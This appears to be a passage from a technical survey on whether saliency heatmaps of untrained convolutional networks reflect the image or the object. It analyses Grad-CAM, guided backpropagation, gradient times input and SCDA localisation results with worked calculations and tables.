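Suppose the network has no pooling and a separate Gaussian readout weight for each position of each activation map. For fixed filters, the HiResCAM value at a position is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ√Y, where Y is again the sum of the squared activations there. With the final ReLU in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' definition, the average over all draws is τ²c(V)‖m‖/√(2π). This is proportional to the patch norm, as for Grad-CAM, except that here it applies only where the readout is active. Without the ReLU, the signed values average to zero, but their average absolute value is still proportional to the patch norm.

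Max pooling passes the gradient only to the strongest response in each block, so the average also depends on how a patch compares with its neighbours.

A single HiResCAM map looks quite different from a single Grad-CAM map. HiResCAM's readout weights are independent across positions, so neighbouring values have unrelated signs even if their patches are identical. On the pale wall, Grad-CAM lights up every position or none, whereas HiResCAM lights up a random half of them. Blurring the HiResCAM map averages many independent values and brings it close to the expected map, so one untrained network can be enough to reveal the brightness pattern. Enlarging the small map to the size of the photograph already blurs it somewhat.

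In *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) found a related effect in the outputs of random networks. As the number of filters grows, these outputs approach a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Without pooling, the process is the same whether all positions share their filters or each has its own, because independent readout weights remove the effect of correlations between positions that come from sharing filters.

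With global average pooling, HiResCAM equals Grad-CAM before its ReLU, so large areas switch together again.

### What rescaling hides

Draelos and Carin describe rescaling Grad-CAM maps to the range from 0 to 1 as standard. This rescaling removes the overall strength of the map. If we divide all the readout weights by 1,000, the logits and the Grad-CAM values also shrink by a factor of 1,000, but the displayed map stays the same.

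The size of Grad-CAM values varies a lot between untrained networks. When the image is completely white and the network uses no padding, the value is the same at every position, so dividing by the maximum turns any positive value into full brightness. About 8% of the positive values are less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the signed sum, and about 5% are more than 1.96 times that standard deviation. The displayed maps for these two groups are identical, although their values differ by a factor of at least 19.

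Rescaling can also make an outline appear. Suppose the input is a white shape on a black background, and the network happens to turn flat patches off. A patch on the shape's edge with three white columns and two black ones is at 39° to a flat patch, so it still has about a 20% chance of being on. If only such edge patches are on, rescaling gives the strongest of them full brightness, even if it is weak.

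A blank map has no positive maximum to divide by. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) uses another common rule, which subtracts the minimum and divides by the difference between the maximum and the minimum. The paper defines this rule only when the two differ. Without a ReLU, this rule gives the least negative position full brightness even when every value in the map is negative.

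The same issue affects comparisons during training. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) plots saliency maps for a network that classifies curves from number theory, with one input per prime number. The map is unstructured noise after the first pass through the training data and is concentrated on the small primes by the seventh. The tutorial divides each map by its largest absolute value, so the noise reaches the same peak height as the later pattern. The plots therefore show how the map's shape changed, but not whether the network became more sensitive to its inputs.

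Drawing every network's map on the same colour scale, with the same lowest and highest values, would keep these differences visible, so a weak map would look weak. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), which studies how people read such maps, treats these two values as separate settings, and anything beyond them saturates. A shared scale works best for networks of the same architecture, since the raw values also depend on the size of the maps and the number of filters.

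### Deeper random networks

In a deeper network, the correlation between two positions of the Grad-CAM map depends on how the earlier layers change the angles. Cho and Saul handle stacked layers by treating ρ from the formula as the cosine of a new angle and applying the formula again. This rule applies directly to Grad-CAM if all layers after the first have filters that cover only one position. For two patches at 90°, the correlation is then 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. Depth therefore makes the whole map more likely to switch on or off together.

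Wider filters also mix neighbouring positions. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) analyses this for networks with infinitely many filters. It calculates the covariance between two positions in the next layer by moving both positions together through the filter's window and averaging the covariances of the activations at each step. For activation functions such as tanh, the effect of depth depends on the spread of the weights and biases. In an ordered phase, all positions approach the same value as depth increases, while in a chaotic phase they become decorrelated. On the boundary between the phases, signals can travel arbitrarily deep, but the only covariance patterns that survive undiminished depend on how far apart two positions are, not on where they are in the image. The map of a very deep plain network may therefore contain little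 information about where anything is.

Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, studied the angle between two whole images instead of two positions in one image. They passed 200 random pairs of images from each dataset through a random layer with 100 filters and a ReLU. For images of Gaussian noise, the cosine of the angle rose as the arc-cosine formula predicts. For Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the cosine hardly changed, and a line fitted to the cosines after the layer as a function of those before it had a slope of about 0.97. They also proved that if the cosine is ρ before the layer, its average value afterwards lies between max(ρ, 0) and (1 + ρ)/2.

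The difference comes from the large areas of almost uniform brightness in natural images. The layer works patch by patch, and in two noise images nearly every pair of corresponding patches is at an angle that the ReLU can shrink. Where two natural images are both flat, the angle between their patches is already 0°, and where one is black, its patch adds nothing to the comparison. For black-and-white images, Nachum and colleagues proved that the change is limited by the number of pixels near the edge of the region where the two white shapes overlap.

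Colour does not break this pattern for most photographs, because their colour channels are similar. The average angle between two channels is about 12.5° across 10,000 ImageNet images. Purer colours could break it, since a pure red image and a pure green one have a cosine of 0 before the layer and only about 0.32 after it, as in the arc-cosine formula.

A single random layer keeps most natural images about as distinguishable as they were, so a map built on its activations can still depend strongly on the image. The layer does make the images slightly more similar, and this effect accumulates with depth and is stronger when the mean is subtracted from the images. Nachum and colleagues found that batch normalisation between the layers has the opposite effect, making the filter responses to different images nearly perpendicular in deep layers. A deep untrained network may therefore give two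 photographs similar maps without batch normalisation but quite different maps with it.

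## Do gradient-based maps of an untrained network reflect the image?

Whether a map reflects the image depends on how the method treats negative signals and whether it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. On an untrained network, guided backpropagation gives a recognisable copy of the photograph, and gradient times input gives a noisy one. The plain gradient is noise if every position has its own readout weights, but it can trace edges if all positions share them.

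As before, figures without a named source are calculated from the one-layer model, which has a separate readout weight for every position and no pooling unless mentioned.

### Guided backpropagation copies the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed the same network, which they call a three-layer CNN. Their Theorem 1 states that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user selects.

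For each patch, guided backpropagation takes the filters that are active there and have a positive readout weight, multiplies each by its weight, and sums the results. It adds this sum to the map at the patch's pixels, so sums from overlapping patches add together.

To find the average, split a filter into a part that points along the patch m and a part at right angles to it. The filter is active only if the part along m is positive. The part at right angles has no influence on this, so it averages to zero. The part along m, counted as zero when the filter is off, is a Gaussian number after a ReLU, and its average is τ/√(2π), or about 0.4τ. The active filters therefore add up to a vector along the patch itself, 0.4τ · m/‖m‖ per filter. The positive readout weights contribute another factor of 0.4τ. Adding up the patches gives the expected map at pixel i:

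E[guided backpropagation at i] = (Vτ²/2π) · xᵢ · Σ 1/‖m‖

The sum runs over all patches that cover the pixel and are not completely black. The average is exact for any number of filters. To get from this average to the image itself, Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same norm and ignore the borders. The sum is then the same for every pixel, and only xᵢ varies.

Leon Sixt pointed out an error in the proof of this theorem, according to the acknowledgements. The average positive readout weight also differs between the main text and the appendix, with 0.8τ in one and 0.4τ in the other. The appendix has the right value, but rescaling the map removes the difference.

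Patch norms differ a lot in a real photograph, and this changes what the copy looks like. The vector m/‖m‖ has length 1 for every patch, so guided backpropagation keeps the patch's direction, which is the pattern of its pixels, but loses its norm. The average Grad-CAM map keeps the norm and loses the direction. The table compares the two methods for 5 × 5 filters, omitting constant factors.

| Area | Average Grad-CAM | Average guided backpropagation |
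|---|---|---|
| Pale wall, brightness 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Dark wall, brightness 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Fur, chessboard of 0.1 and 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 and 6.7 |
| Black area | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives all flat areas the same value, except black ones, so the two walls look identical. The fur keeps its texture, with values three times as high in the lighter pixels as in the darker ones. The map looks like the photograph with its shading evened out, which may be part of why people find these maps crisp. If the software first subtracts the average brightness, flat areas lighter than average all get one positive value, and darker ones all get the same value with a minus sign.

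Guided Grad-CAM, which Adebayo and colleagues also tested, multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps pixel by pixel. In the untrained network, the guided backpropagation map is roughly the pixel divided by the local norm, and the Grad-CAM map is on average proportional to the local norm, so their product is roughly the original photograph wherever the Grad-CAM map is nonzero.

The norm alone can also look like a picture. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) ran images forwards through random convolutional networks and averaged the channels at the end. They proved that as the number of filters grows, each output pixel approaches a constant times a weighted norm of the input pixels in its receptive field. Each input pixel is weighted by the number of paths from it to that output pixel. For one layer of 256 Gaussian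 filters, their bound implies that the angle between the output and this limit is at most 17° in at least 90% of networks.

They also trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a VGG, a widely used plain convolutional network, with random weights. The reconstructions were more accurate than those from a VGG trained to classify images, and the gap widened in deeper layers. So the activations of an untrained network can retain most of the image, and when information is missing from a heatmap, it is often because the heatmap method discarded it.

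### Why the plain gradient is noise here

The plain gradient uses every active filter, including those with negative readout weights. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the average map is zero. Nie and colleagues conclude that the map is random noise with little information about the image, but a zero average is not enough to show this. Gradient times input also averages to zero in a linear model, although its individual maps contain the photograph.

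The variance of the gradient at a pixel does not depend on the image. A filter and its negative are equally likely, and for any patch that is not black, exactly one of the two is active. Both have the same products of weights, so setting these products to zero for inactive filters exactly halves their average. The variance is therefore Vτ⁴/2 times the number of patches that cover the pixel, and different pixels are uncorrelated. This symmetry also means that an image-dependent term in one version of the paper's appendix, argued there to be too small to matter, is exactly zero.

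When the network has many filters, the map is close to Gaussian noise with the same distribution for every photograph, so a viewer who does not know the weights can learn almost nothing about the image from it.

Black areas are an exception in networks without biases. Every filter outputs zero on a black patch, and common software sets a ReLU's slope to zero when its input is zero. The gradient of an MNIST digit is then noise near the strokes and exactly zero elsewhere, which shows roughly where the digit is. Subtracting the average brightness or adding random biases removes this effect.

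Like guided backpropagation, DeconvNet (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) blocks negative backward signals, but it does so regardless of whether a unit was active. In the one-layer network without pooling, the image can affect the map only through which units are active, so a given untrained network produces exactly the same DeconvNet map for every image.

Max pooling changes this because it passes the backward signal only to the position with the largest response in each block. Nie and colleagues argue that this position usually has a positive response, so pooling does much of the selection that DeconvNet omits. When they added a pooling layer to their random network, the DeconvNet map of a tabby cat changed from noise to a recognisable picture, while the other two maps hardly changed.

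The picture had a strange texture, which they attribute to blocks where the argument fails. Such blocks should be common, because in a flat area about half of the filters have a negative response at every position of a block, and the pooling layer receives only zeros from them. If the software still passes the signal to one of those zeros, these filters cancel the active ones on average. DeconvNet should then recover texture and edges much better than flat areas.

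### How many filters a copy needs

The expected map is exact for a single filter, but one network's map resembles the expected map only if the network has enough filters to average out the noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the permitted error. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, p is 27, and an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of 1,000 filters. With τ = 1, the averaged vector has length 0.4, so an error of 0.1 is a quarter of its length.

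Their estimate covers a single patch and leaves out the randomness of the readout weights. It also leaves out the help that a pixel gets from overlapping patches. With all three included, the ratio of a pixel's average value to its standard deviation in a flat area is about

(1/π) · √(nV/p)

where n is the number of patches covering the pixel. For a greyscale image and filters that move one pixel at a time, n equals p, and the ratio depends only on the number of filters. In a fully connected network each unit sees the whole image, so n is 1 and p is enormous.

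This explains most of what Nie and colleagues saw when they varied the network's width. The filters in their convolutional network covered 7 × 7 pixels in three colour channels and moved two pixels at a time.

| Random network | Ratio of average to noise | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 0.73 | better than any fully connected network they tried |
| Convolutional, 256 filters | 1.47 | recognisable cat |
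| Fully connected, 4,096 units, full-size image | 0.05 | noise |
| Fully connected, 70,000 units, 64 × 64 image | 0.76 | worse than 64 convolutional filters |

The 70,000 units are level with the 64 filters on this ratio, although the convolutional map looked better. One likely reason is that the convolutional network received the image at 224 × 224 pixels, so the eye had twelve times as many noisy pixels to average over.

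### Deeper random networks

To extend the theorem, Nie and colleagues argue that the signals arriving at the first layer of a deep random network are again approximately independent, zero-mean Gaussians. The deeper layers then act like a single random readout, so the earlier analysis applies.

This approximation is questionable for guided backpropagation. The proof treats each weight as independent of whether the unit it feeds into is active. But the weights of active units tend to match their inputs, which is why guided backpropagation copies the image. For two 3 × 3 convolutional layers of equal width, the average signal that the proof neglects is about a third of the standard deviation. This average is the same for every class and largest for the units that responded most strongly to the image, so the neglected effect should help the map follow the image.

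Their experiments support this conclusion. On a VGG-16 with random weights (13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers), guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the cat in fine detail, while the plain gradient gave noise. A trained VGG-16 gave a less complete copy, with parts of the background missing. Results on a ResNet-50 with random weights were similar, apart from a grid-like texture that they suspect comes from the skip connections. Layers that move their filters two pixels at a time could also cause it, because they treat neighbouring pixels differently in a repeating pattern.

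### Why the class has so little influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain how a backward pass can lose all information about the class. They studied methods that pass back "relevance" instead of the gradient. Under the simplest rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation all use this rule.

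Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units and keeps two thirds of each unit's relevance in place while moving one third to the other unit. Two classes that start with relevance (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart. After one layer they have (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which are 37° apart. The angle is 13° after two layers and 4° after three. Once the angle is close to zero, the choice of class can only change the overall strength of the map, and rescaling the map removes that difference.

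Sixt and colleagues proved that any product of non-negative matrices behaves this way as the number of layers grows, if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The theorem doesn't assume training, so it holds for random weights too. In a simulation with random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, non-negative matrices merged all directions into one, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

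They then measured the effect in trained networks by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors. On 200 images, the pairs reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with every modified method they tested, except DeepLIFT and the version of relevance propagation equivalent to gradient times input. In convolutional layers with small filters, the vectors merge mostly within each neighbourhood, so the last layers can still make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker but can't change the fine detail.

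The plain gradient avoids this convergence because its matrices contain negative entries. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals but still multiplies by negative weights, and its backward ReLU makes the procedure non-linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Sixt and colleagues call this "a different failure" and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. In Sixt and colleagues' measurements, guided backpropagation still converged like the other methods.

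### When the plain gradient traces edges

Adebayo and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion about the plain gradient. They considered a network with a single 3 × 3 filter whose logit is the sum of its activation map. Away from the borders, the gradient at a pixel is

Σ aₖwₖ, with k running over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel

wₖ is the weight that lies on the pixel when the filter is at position k, and aₖ is 1 if the filter is active at that position and 0 if not. The image affects each interior value of the map only through these nine on-or-off states, so the interior can contain at most 2⁹ = 512 different values.

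In a uniform region the filter is either on everywhere or off everywhere, so the gradient is constant and equals either the sum of the nine weights or zero. At an edge, the filter can be on at some of the nine positions covering a pixel and off at others, which gives a different value. For example, a filter with weights (−2, 1) applied to the strip (1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4) is on only where it straddles the step from 1 to 4. The gradient is (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0), which is nonzero only at the two pixels beside the edge.

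If we reverse the strip, the filter is off everywhere and the edge disappears. The probability that a random filter is on for one patch and off for another is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the patches. For a flat patch and a patch with two white columns and one black column, this probability is 20%. If the columns have brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.6 instead of white and black, it is only 6%. A single random filter is therefore an unreliable edge detector, and faint edges need many filters to show up.

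This does not contradict the noise result, because the readouts differ. Summing the activation map gives every position the same readout weight, as global average pooling does. All flat areas then receive the same combination of filters, so the gradient is constant across them and changes at edges. In the network of Nie and colleagues, every position has its own random readout weight, so neighbouring pixels in a flat area receive unrelated combinations. The on-or-off states still contain the edges, but the random weights obscure them in the gradient.

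Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps a similar principle applies" to stacked convolutional layers. In their one-filter network, the backward signal is +1 at every position, so guided backpropagation blocks nothing and gives the same result as the plain gradient. That example can't explain why the two methods behave so differently in larger networks.

They also compared heatmaps of a trained Inception v3 network with the output of an edge detector. The two looked strikingly similar, and the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants matched most closely. When they reduced an image to its edges, the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same.

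Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison with a detector that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. Its output resembled that of guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16, except that guided backpropagation left out some of the background. A plausible outline is therefore poor evidence that a heatmap reflects anything learned. However, the resemblance does not show that the method ignores the network, since a trained network may well use edges.

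### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input and integrated gradients both contain the pixel values as a factor. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) points out that this factor does not depend on the model's parameters, and uses this to explain why the image is visible in these maps when the weights are random.

Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs, pixel by pixel, by random vectors instead of a network's gradients. For each photograph, they compared the products from two different vectors. The photograph dominated both products, even when the vectors differed drastically. They conclude that if gradients look like noise, a method that multiplies them by the input could mostly return the input.

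The effect is strongest for sparse images. If a fifth of the pixels are white, the rest are black, and the random vectors are Gaussian, the absolute values of the two products have a correlation of 0.58. The correlation is high because the black pixels are zero in both products, whatever the random numbers are. For a photograph with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation is only 0.26. If we keep the signs, the correlation is zero in both cases, because the signs are random.

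How much of the image a viewer can see in a gradient-based map depends on how the map is displayed. A map of absolute values shows the picture, while one that uses separate colours for positive and negative values shows a speckled version of it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give a black cat a score of zero whether or not the network relies on it, and with a white baseline they give the white parts of the image a score of zero.

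### Changing the class

Nie and colleagues also measured how much each method's map depends on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and computed the Euclidean distance between their maps, using both a VGG-16 with random weights and a trained one. In both networks, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet.

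The one-layer model predicts this for random weights. Two classes have independent readout weights, so their plain gradients are unrelated noise. If we scale each map to length 1, they are about 1.41 apart, the distance between two vectors at right angles. The guided backpropagation maps for two classes both contain the same copy of the image, so they are closer together, about 0.66 apart in flat areas with the 256 filters of the earlier experiment.

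Nie and colleagues take the large distance as evidence that the plain gradient highlights the pixels that matter for a class. The distance alone can't support this, because the gradients of the random network also change a lot with the class, as its Grad-CAM maps do.

A similar problem affects tests that replace learned weights with random ones and give higher scores to maps that change. Binder (2022) showed that heatmaps of random noise easily score high on such tests.

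## Can the heatmap of an untrained network find the object?

An untrained ResNet-50 can locate the object in a photograph almost as often as a trained one if the heatmap is the sum of the activation maps. If the heatmap is instead a CAM with random class weights, the untrained network does worse on ImageNet than a box around the whole picture. Cao and Wu (2021), who reported both results in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, suggest that the sum works because backgrounds have little texture, but part of the success may come from photographers putting the object in the middle.

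### Adding up the activation maps

Cao and Wu used SCDA (selective convolutional descriptor aggregation), a 2017 method for locating objects without training on box annotations. SCDA adds up the last activation maps with equal weights, so the resulting map is the same for every class. It then marks each position where the sum is above the map's mean. In the four-pixel network, the activation maps (1, 2, 0) and (1, 4, 4) add up to (2, 6, 4), whose mean is 4, so SCDA marks only the second position. In a ResNet-50, it adds up 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 values, and the marked positions determine the predicted box.

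The original method relied on trained networks. Cao and Wu replaced the trained weights with random ones and averaged the results over three random draws. They used ImageNet and CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 50% of the area that the two boxes cover together. A box of the right size still passes if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. Boxes below the threshold all score zero, whether the overlap is 49.9% or 1%, as *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out.

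| Correct boxes (%) | ImageNet, random weights | ImageNet, trained | CUB-200, random weights | CUB-200, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDA, ResNet-50 | 48.2 | 51.9 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| CAM, ResNet-50 | 33.8 | 52.9 | 26.0 | 50.0 |
| Whole image as the box | 38.8 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Training improves SCDA by only 3 to 4 points, but it improves CAM by 19 points on ImageNet and 24 on CUB-200. On ImageNet, CAM with an untrained network scores 5 points below a box drawn around the whole image, which requires no network.

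On CUB-200, the random CAM beats the whole-image box, but that box is easy to beat. It is correct only if the bird's box fills at least half of the picture, which is true of 19.1% of the photographs. A smaller box is more likely to be correct even if its position has little to do with the bird.

### Why equal weights beat random ones

Cao and Wu attribute the drop for CAM to its reliance on trained readout weights. The one-layer model from the earlier sections suggests why the drop is so large when those weights are random, though this is an inference from a much simpler network than a ResNet-50.

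Each filter's activation averages 0.4τ‖m‖, so the expected SCDA map, which sums the activations of V filters, is 0.4Vτ‖m‖. Like the average Grad-CAM map, it is proportional to the patch norm. The activations are never negative, so their sum grows as filters are added, while their random differences partly cancel. The average of the sum is about 0.68√V times its standard deviation between networks. This ratio is 5.5 for 64 filters and 31 for 2,048, so almost every untrained network with that many filters gives nearly the same SCDA map.

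In a CAM of an untrained network, the readout weights have random signs, so the average is zero for any number of filters. Adding filters therefore doesn't bring a single map closer to a picture of the patch norms.

### Is it the texture?

Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to output zero where there is little texture, especially in deep networks. Background positions would then contain many zeros and have a low sum. To test this, they varied the network's depth and activation function. The table shows some of their results for SCDA with random weights.

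| Untrained network | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (16 blocks) | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-50 cut to 4 blocks | 42.1 | 31.8 |
| ResNet-50 extended to 32 blocks | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| ResNet-50 without skip connections | 50.8 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-50 with softplus | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-50 with sigmoid | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50 with arctan | 36.6 | 18.1 |
| Inception v3 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| VGG-19 | 41.4 | 34.2 |
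| AlexNet | 34.6 | 24.8 |
| ViT-Base (vision transformer) | 40.5 | 31.9 |

Depth clearly helps. Cao and Wu also removed whole stages from the end of the ResNet-50, and with only the first stage left it scored 41.3 and 30.5. But removing stages also makes the activation maps finer, so the comparison between 4, 16 and 32 blocks isolates the effect of depth better. Even in that comparison, a deeper network combines information from a larger part of the image at each position, so the gain may have nothing to do with ReLUs switching off.

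In a plain network without biases, any input that is not entirely zero switches a ReLU on with probability ½, at any depth and whether the region is flat or textured. The conjecture is therefore wrong about how often ReLUs switch off in these networks.

Max pooling is an exception, because it does favour texture in the way the conjecture requires. In a flat area, all the responses in a 2 × 2 block are the same, so the pooled value is zero half of the time. In a textured area the responses differ, and the pooled value is zero only if all four are negative. If they were independent, this would happen one time in 16, and the average pooled value would be 2.6 times that of a flat area with the same patch norm. But a VGG has several max-pooling layers and locates objects less well than a ResNet-50, which has only one before its last activation maps.

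The results for other activation functions also suggest that zeros are not essential. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that never outputs zero, gave the best scores of any ResNet-50 variant, though they also varied more between draws, with standard deviations of about 3 points. ELU, which outputs negative values for negative inputs, scored 49.3 and 46.6.

Whether the average output rises with the patch norm seems to matter more. It does for ReLU, softplus and ELU, because their curves bend upwards. Arctan's positive and negative outputs cancel, so its average is zero for every patch, while the sigmoid's is always ½. The expected SCDA map in the one-layer model is therefore blank for both.

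This fits the arctan results, which are slightly below the whole-image box on both datasets. On ImageNet, the sigmoid ResNet-50 does better than the model predicts, perhaps because skip connections add a positive signal before the sigmoid and upset the balance. In a VGG-16, which has no skip connections, the sigmoid scored 39.8 and 18.2, about the same as the whole-image box. SELU, which scored 50.4 and 45.4, is harder to explain because its average output first falls, then rises with the norm.

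Texture can still make a region stand out by raising its patch norm. *Texture synthesis using shallow convolutional networks with random filters* found that shallow random networks produce more similar features for two patches of the same texture than for patches of different textures. But SCDA keeps only the sum of the features at each position, which discards most of this information.

Cao and Wu conclude from the vision transformer's results that the effect is specific to convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Training improved its SCDA score by 10 points on ImageNet and 17 on CUB-200, far more than it improved the ResNet-50's. But the untrained transformer did about as well as the untrained VGG-19 on ImageNet and better than AlexNet on both datasets, and both of those networks are convolutional.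 A network's particular design seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses convolution.

*Tobias* (Cao and Wu, 2024), a journal version of the work, adds a theoretical analysis. It is by the same two researchers, so it is not an independent replication.

### What would a centred box score?

The main tables of *A Random CNN Sees Objects* don't include a centred box for comparison, which matters because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested a heatmap that is the same round, central blob for every photograph. With the same 50% rule, it scored 52.5% on ImageNet and 59.7% on CUB-200. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) explains that this blob is equivalent to a centred square box whose size depends on the threshold.

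These scores are higher than those of both the untrained and the trained ResNet-50 with SCDA. On CUB-200, the blob also scores almost 10 points higher than the trained CAM in the first table.

The comparison favours the blob, because Choe and colleagues use whichever threshold gives the best score on each dataset, while SCDA always uses the mean. In their evaluation, a trained ResNet-50 with CAM scored 64.2 and 73.2, compared with 52.9 and 50.0 for Cao and Wu. Choe and colleagues also trained their CUB-200 network on the birds themselves, so the threshold is not the only difference. Still, an untrained SCDA map might improve with a better threshold. A fair test would use one threshold for SCDA and one size for the centred box, both chosen on the same separate set of photographs.

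Even so, the blob beats the whole-image box by 14 points on ImageNet and 41 on CUB-200, just by shrinking that box towards the centre without using the picture. Trained networks don't always beat the blob either. When Choe and colleagues trained networks on CUB-200 with randomly chosen settings, about 66% of the runs scored below it.

Padding alone can also make an untrained network produce a centred box. If the signal reaching the last layer is uniform over a 7 × 7 grid, and the layer surrounds it with zeros before applying 3 × 3 filters, the expected sum in the one-layer model is proportional to 3 at the 25 inner positions, 2.4 along the edges and 2 in the corners. The mean is 2.7, so SCDA marks only the inner positions, which form a centred box covering 51% of an empty image. That box would count as correct for an object that fills the image, and for any object that lies inside the box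 and covers at least 26% of the image.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Deeper networks apply padding more often, and removing the skip connections, which carry a signal past the padded layers, slightly improved the score. The vision transformer does not pad its image this way, and it did worse than the ResNet-50. But VGG-19 also pads every convolutional layer and scored only 41.4 on ImageNet, and some of the example heatmaps highlight several objects in one photograph, which a centred box can't do. So padding is probably only part of the explanation. Cropping the photographs to put the object near a corner would show how often the predicted box moves with it.

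Cao and Wu provide some indirect evidence that the maps find the object better than chance. They used the maps in self-supervised training, which means training on photographs without labels. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, kept the eight with the highest SCDA values and replaced the rest with patches from another photograph. After training on 10,000 ImageNet images, a strict measure of object detection rose from 45.9 to 48.5. Keeping eight random patches instead gave 47.4, so more than half of the improvement required no information about the object. Keeping the eight patches nearest the centre would have been a more useful control.

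### Object-shaped maps from the architecture

Later work has found other kinds of visual structure in untrained networks, though it doesn't always help locate objects. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks with brain scans of people looking at pictures. At 224 × 224 pixels, an untrained network matched activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one did. The match was weak (correlation 0.053), and the advantage disappeared at 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in training.

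In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) measured directly whether saliency falls on the object. They gave several networks lateral inhibition, a fixed rule that strengthens or weakens each unit according to the average of its neighbours in the layer's input. They based the rule on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. They compared the average size of the plain gradient on and around an MNIST digit with its average size elsewhere in the image. The table shows their logarithmic scores converted to ratios.

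| Gradient per pixel, digit relative to background | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no inhibition | 12 | 3 |
| Convolutional, with inhibition | 8 | 13 |
| Fully connected, no inhibition | 1 | 2 |
| Fully connected, with inhibition | 2.3 | 5 |

The ordinary convolutional network's map was strongly aligned with the object before training, and training weakened the alignment. Lateral inhibition can't be responsible for the initial alignment, since the untrained network without it scored higher. The fully connected network without inhibition had no alignment before training, which suggests that convolution is important, although the two networks also differ in depth and normalisation. Cohen and Gilmore rescale the images so that black is −1 instead of 0, and their networks use tanh, so the alignment doesn't come from black backgrounds having a gradient of exactly zero, as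 in the ReLU networks of the previous section.

The rule does make a difference after training. When Cohen and Gilmore replaced it with a simple blur of the same input, the trained convolutional network's ratio was only 2 to 3.

They also checked whether the trained networks relied on the pixels that the maps highlight, by replacing either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with noise. For the convolutional network with inhibition, noise on the digit lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 60.5%, while noise on the background lowered it only to 96.3%, which agrees with the network's map. Without inhibition, noise on the background lowered accuracy to 67.0% and noise on the digit only to 74.4%, even though the gradient was three times as strong on the digit.

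The fully connected network with inhibition failed the same check. Its gradient was five times as strong on the digit as on the background, yet its accuracy fell further with noise on the background (to 79.8%) than with noise on the digit (to 85.3%). When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the part of the gradient that passes through the fixed rule, almost nothing was left, so the digit in the saliency map came from the rule rather than the learned weights.

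## How different are maps from trained and untrained networks, and is the comparison fair?

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers changes its plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps substantially but leaves its guided backpropagation maps almost the same. This comparison fairly tests whether a method responds to the weights at all. It is a poor way to rank methods that do respond, because noisy maps change more than clean ones and the result also depends on the task, which layers are randomized and how similarity is measured.

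### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained network's maps with those of the same network after randomising its weights. In cascading randomisation, they randomised one more layer at each step, from the logits down towards the input, until the whole network was untrained. In independent randomisation, they randomised a single layer and kept the learned weights in all the others, to see which layers a map depends on.

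The ImageNet experiments used a trained Inception v3, a large convolutional classifier, and randomised it in 17 steps. Other experiments used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The new weights came from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

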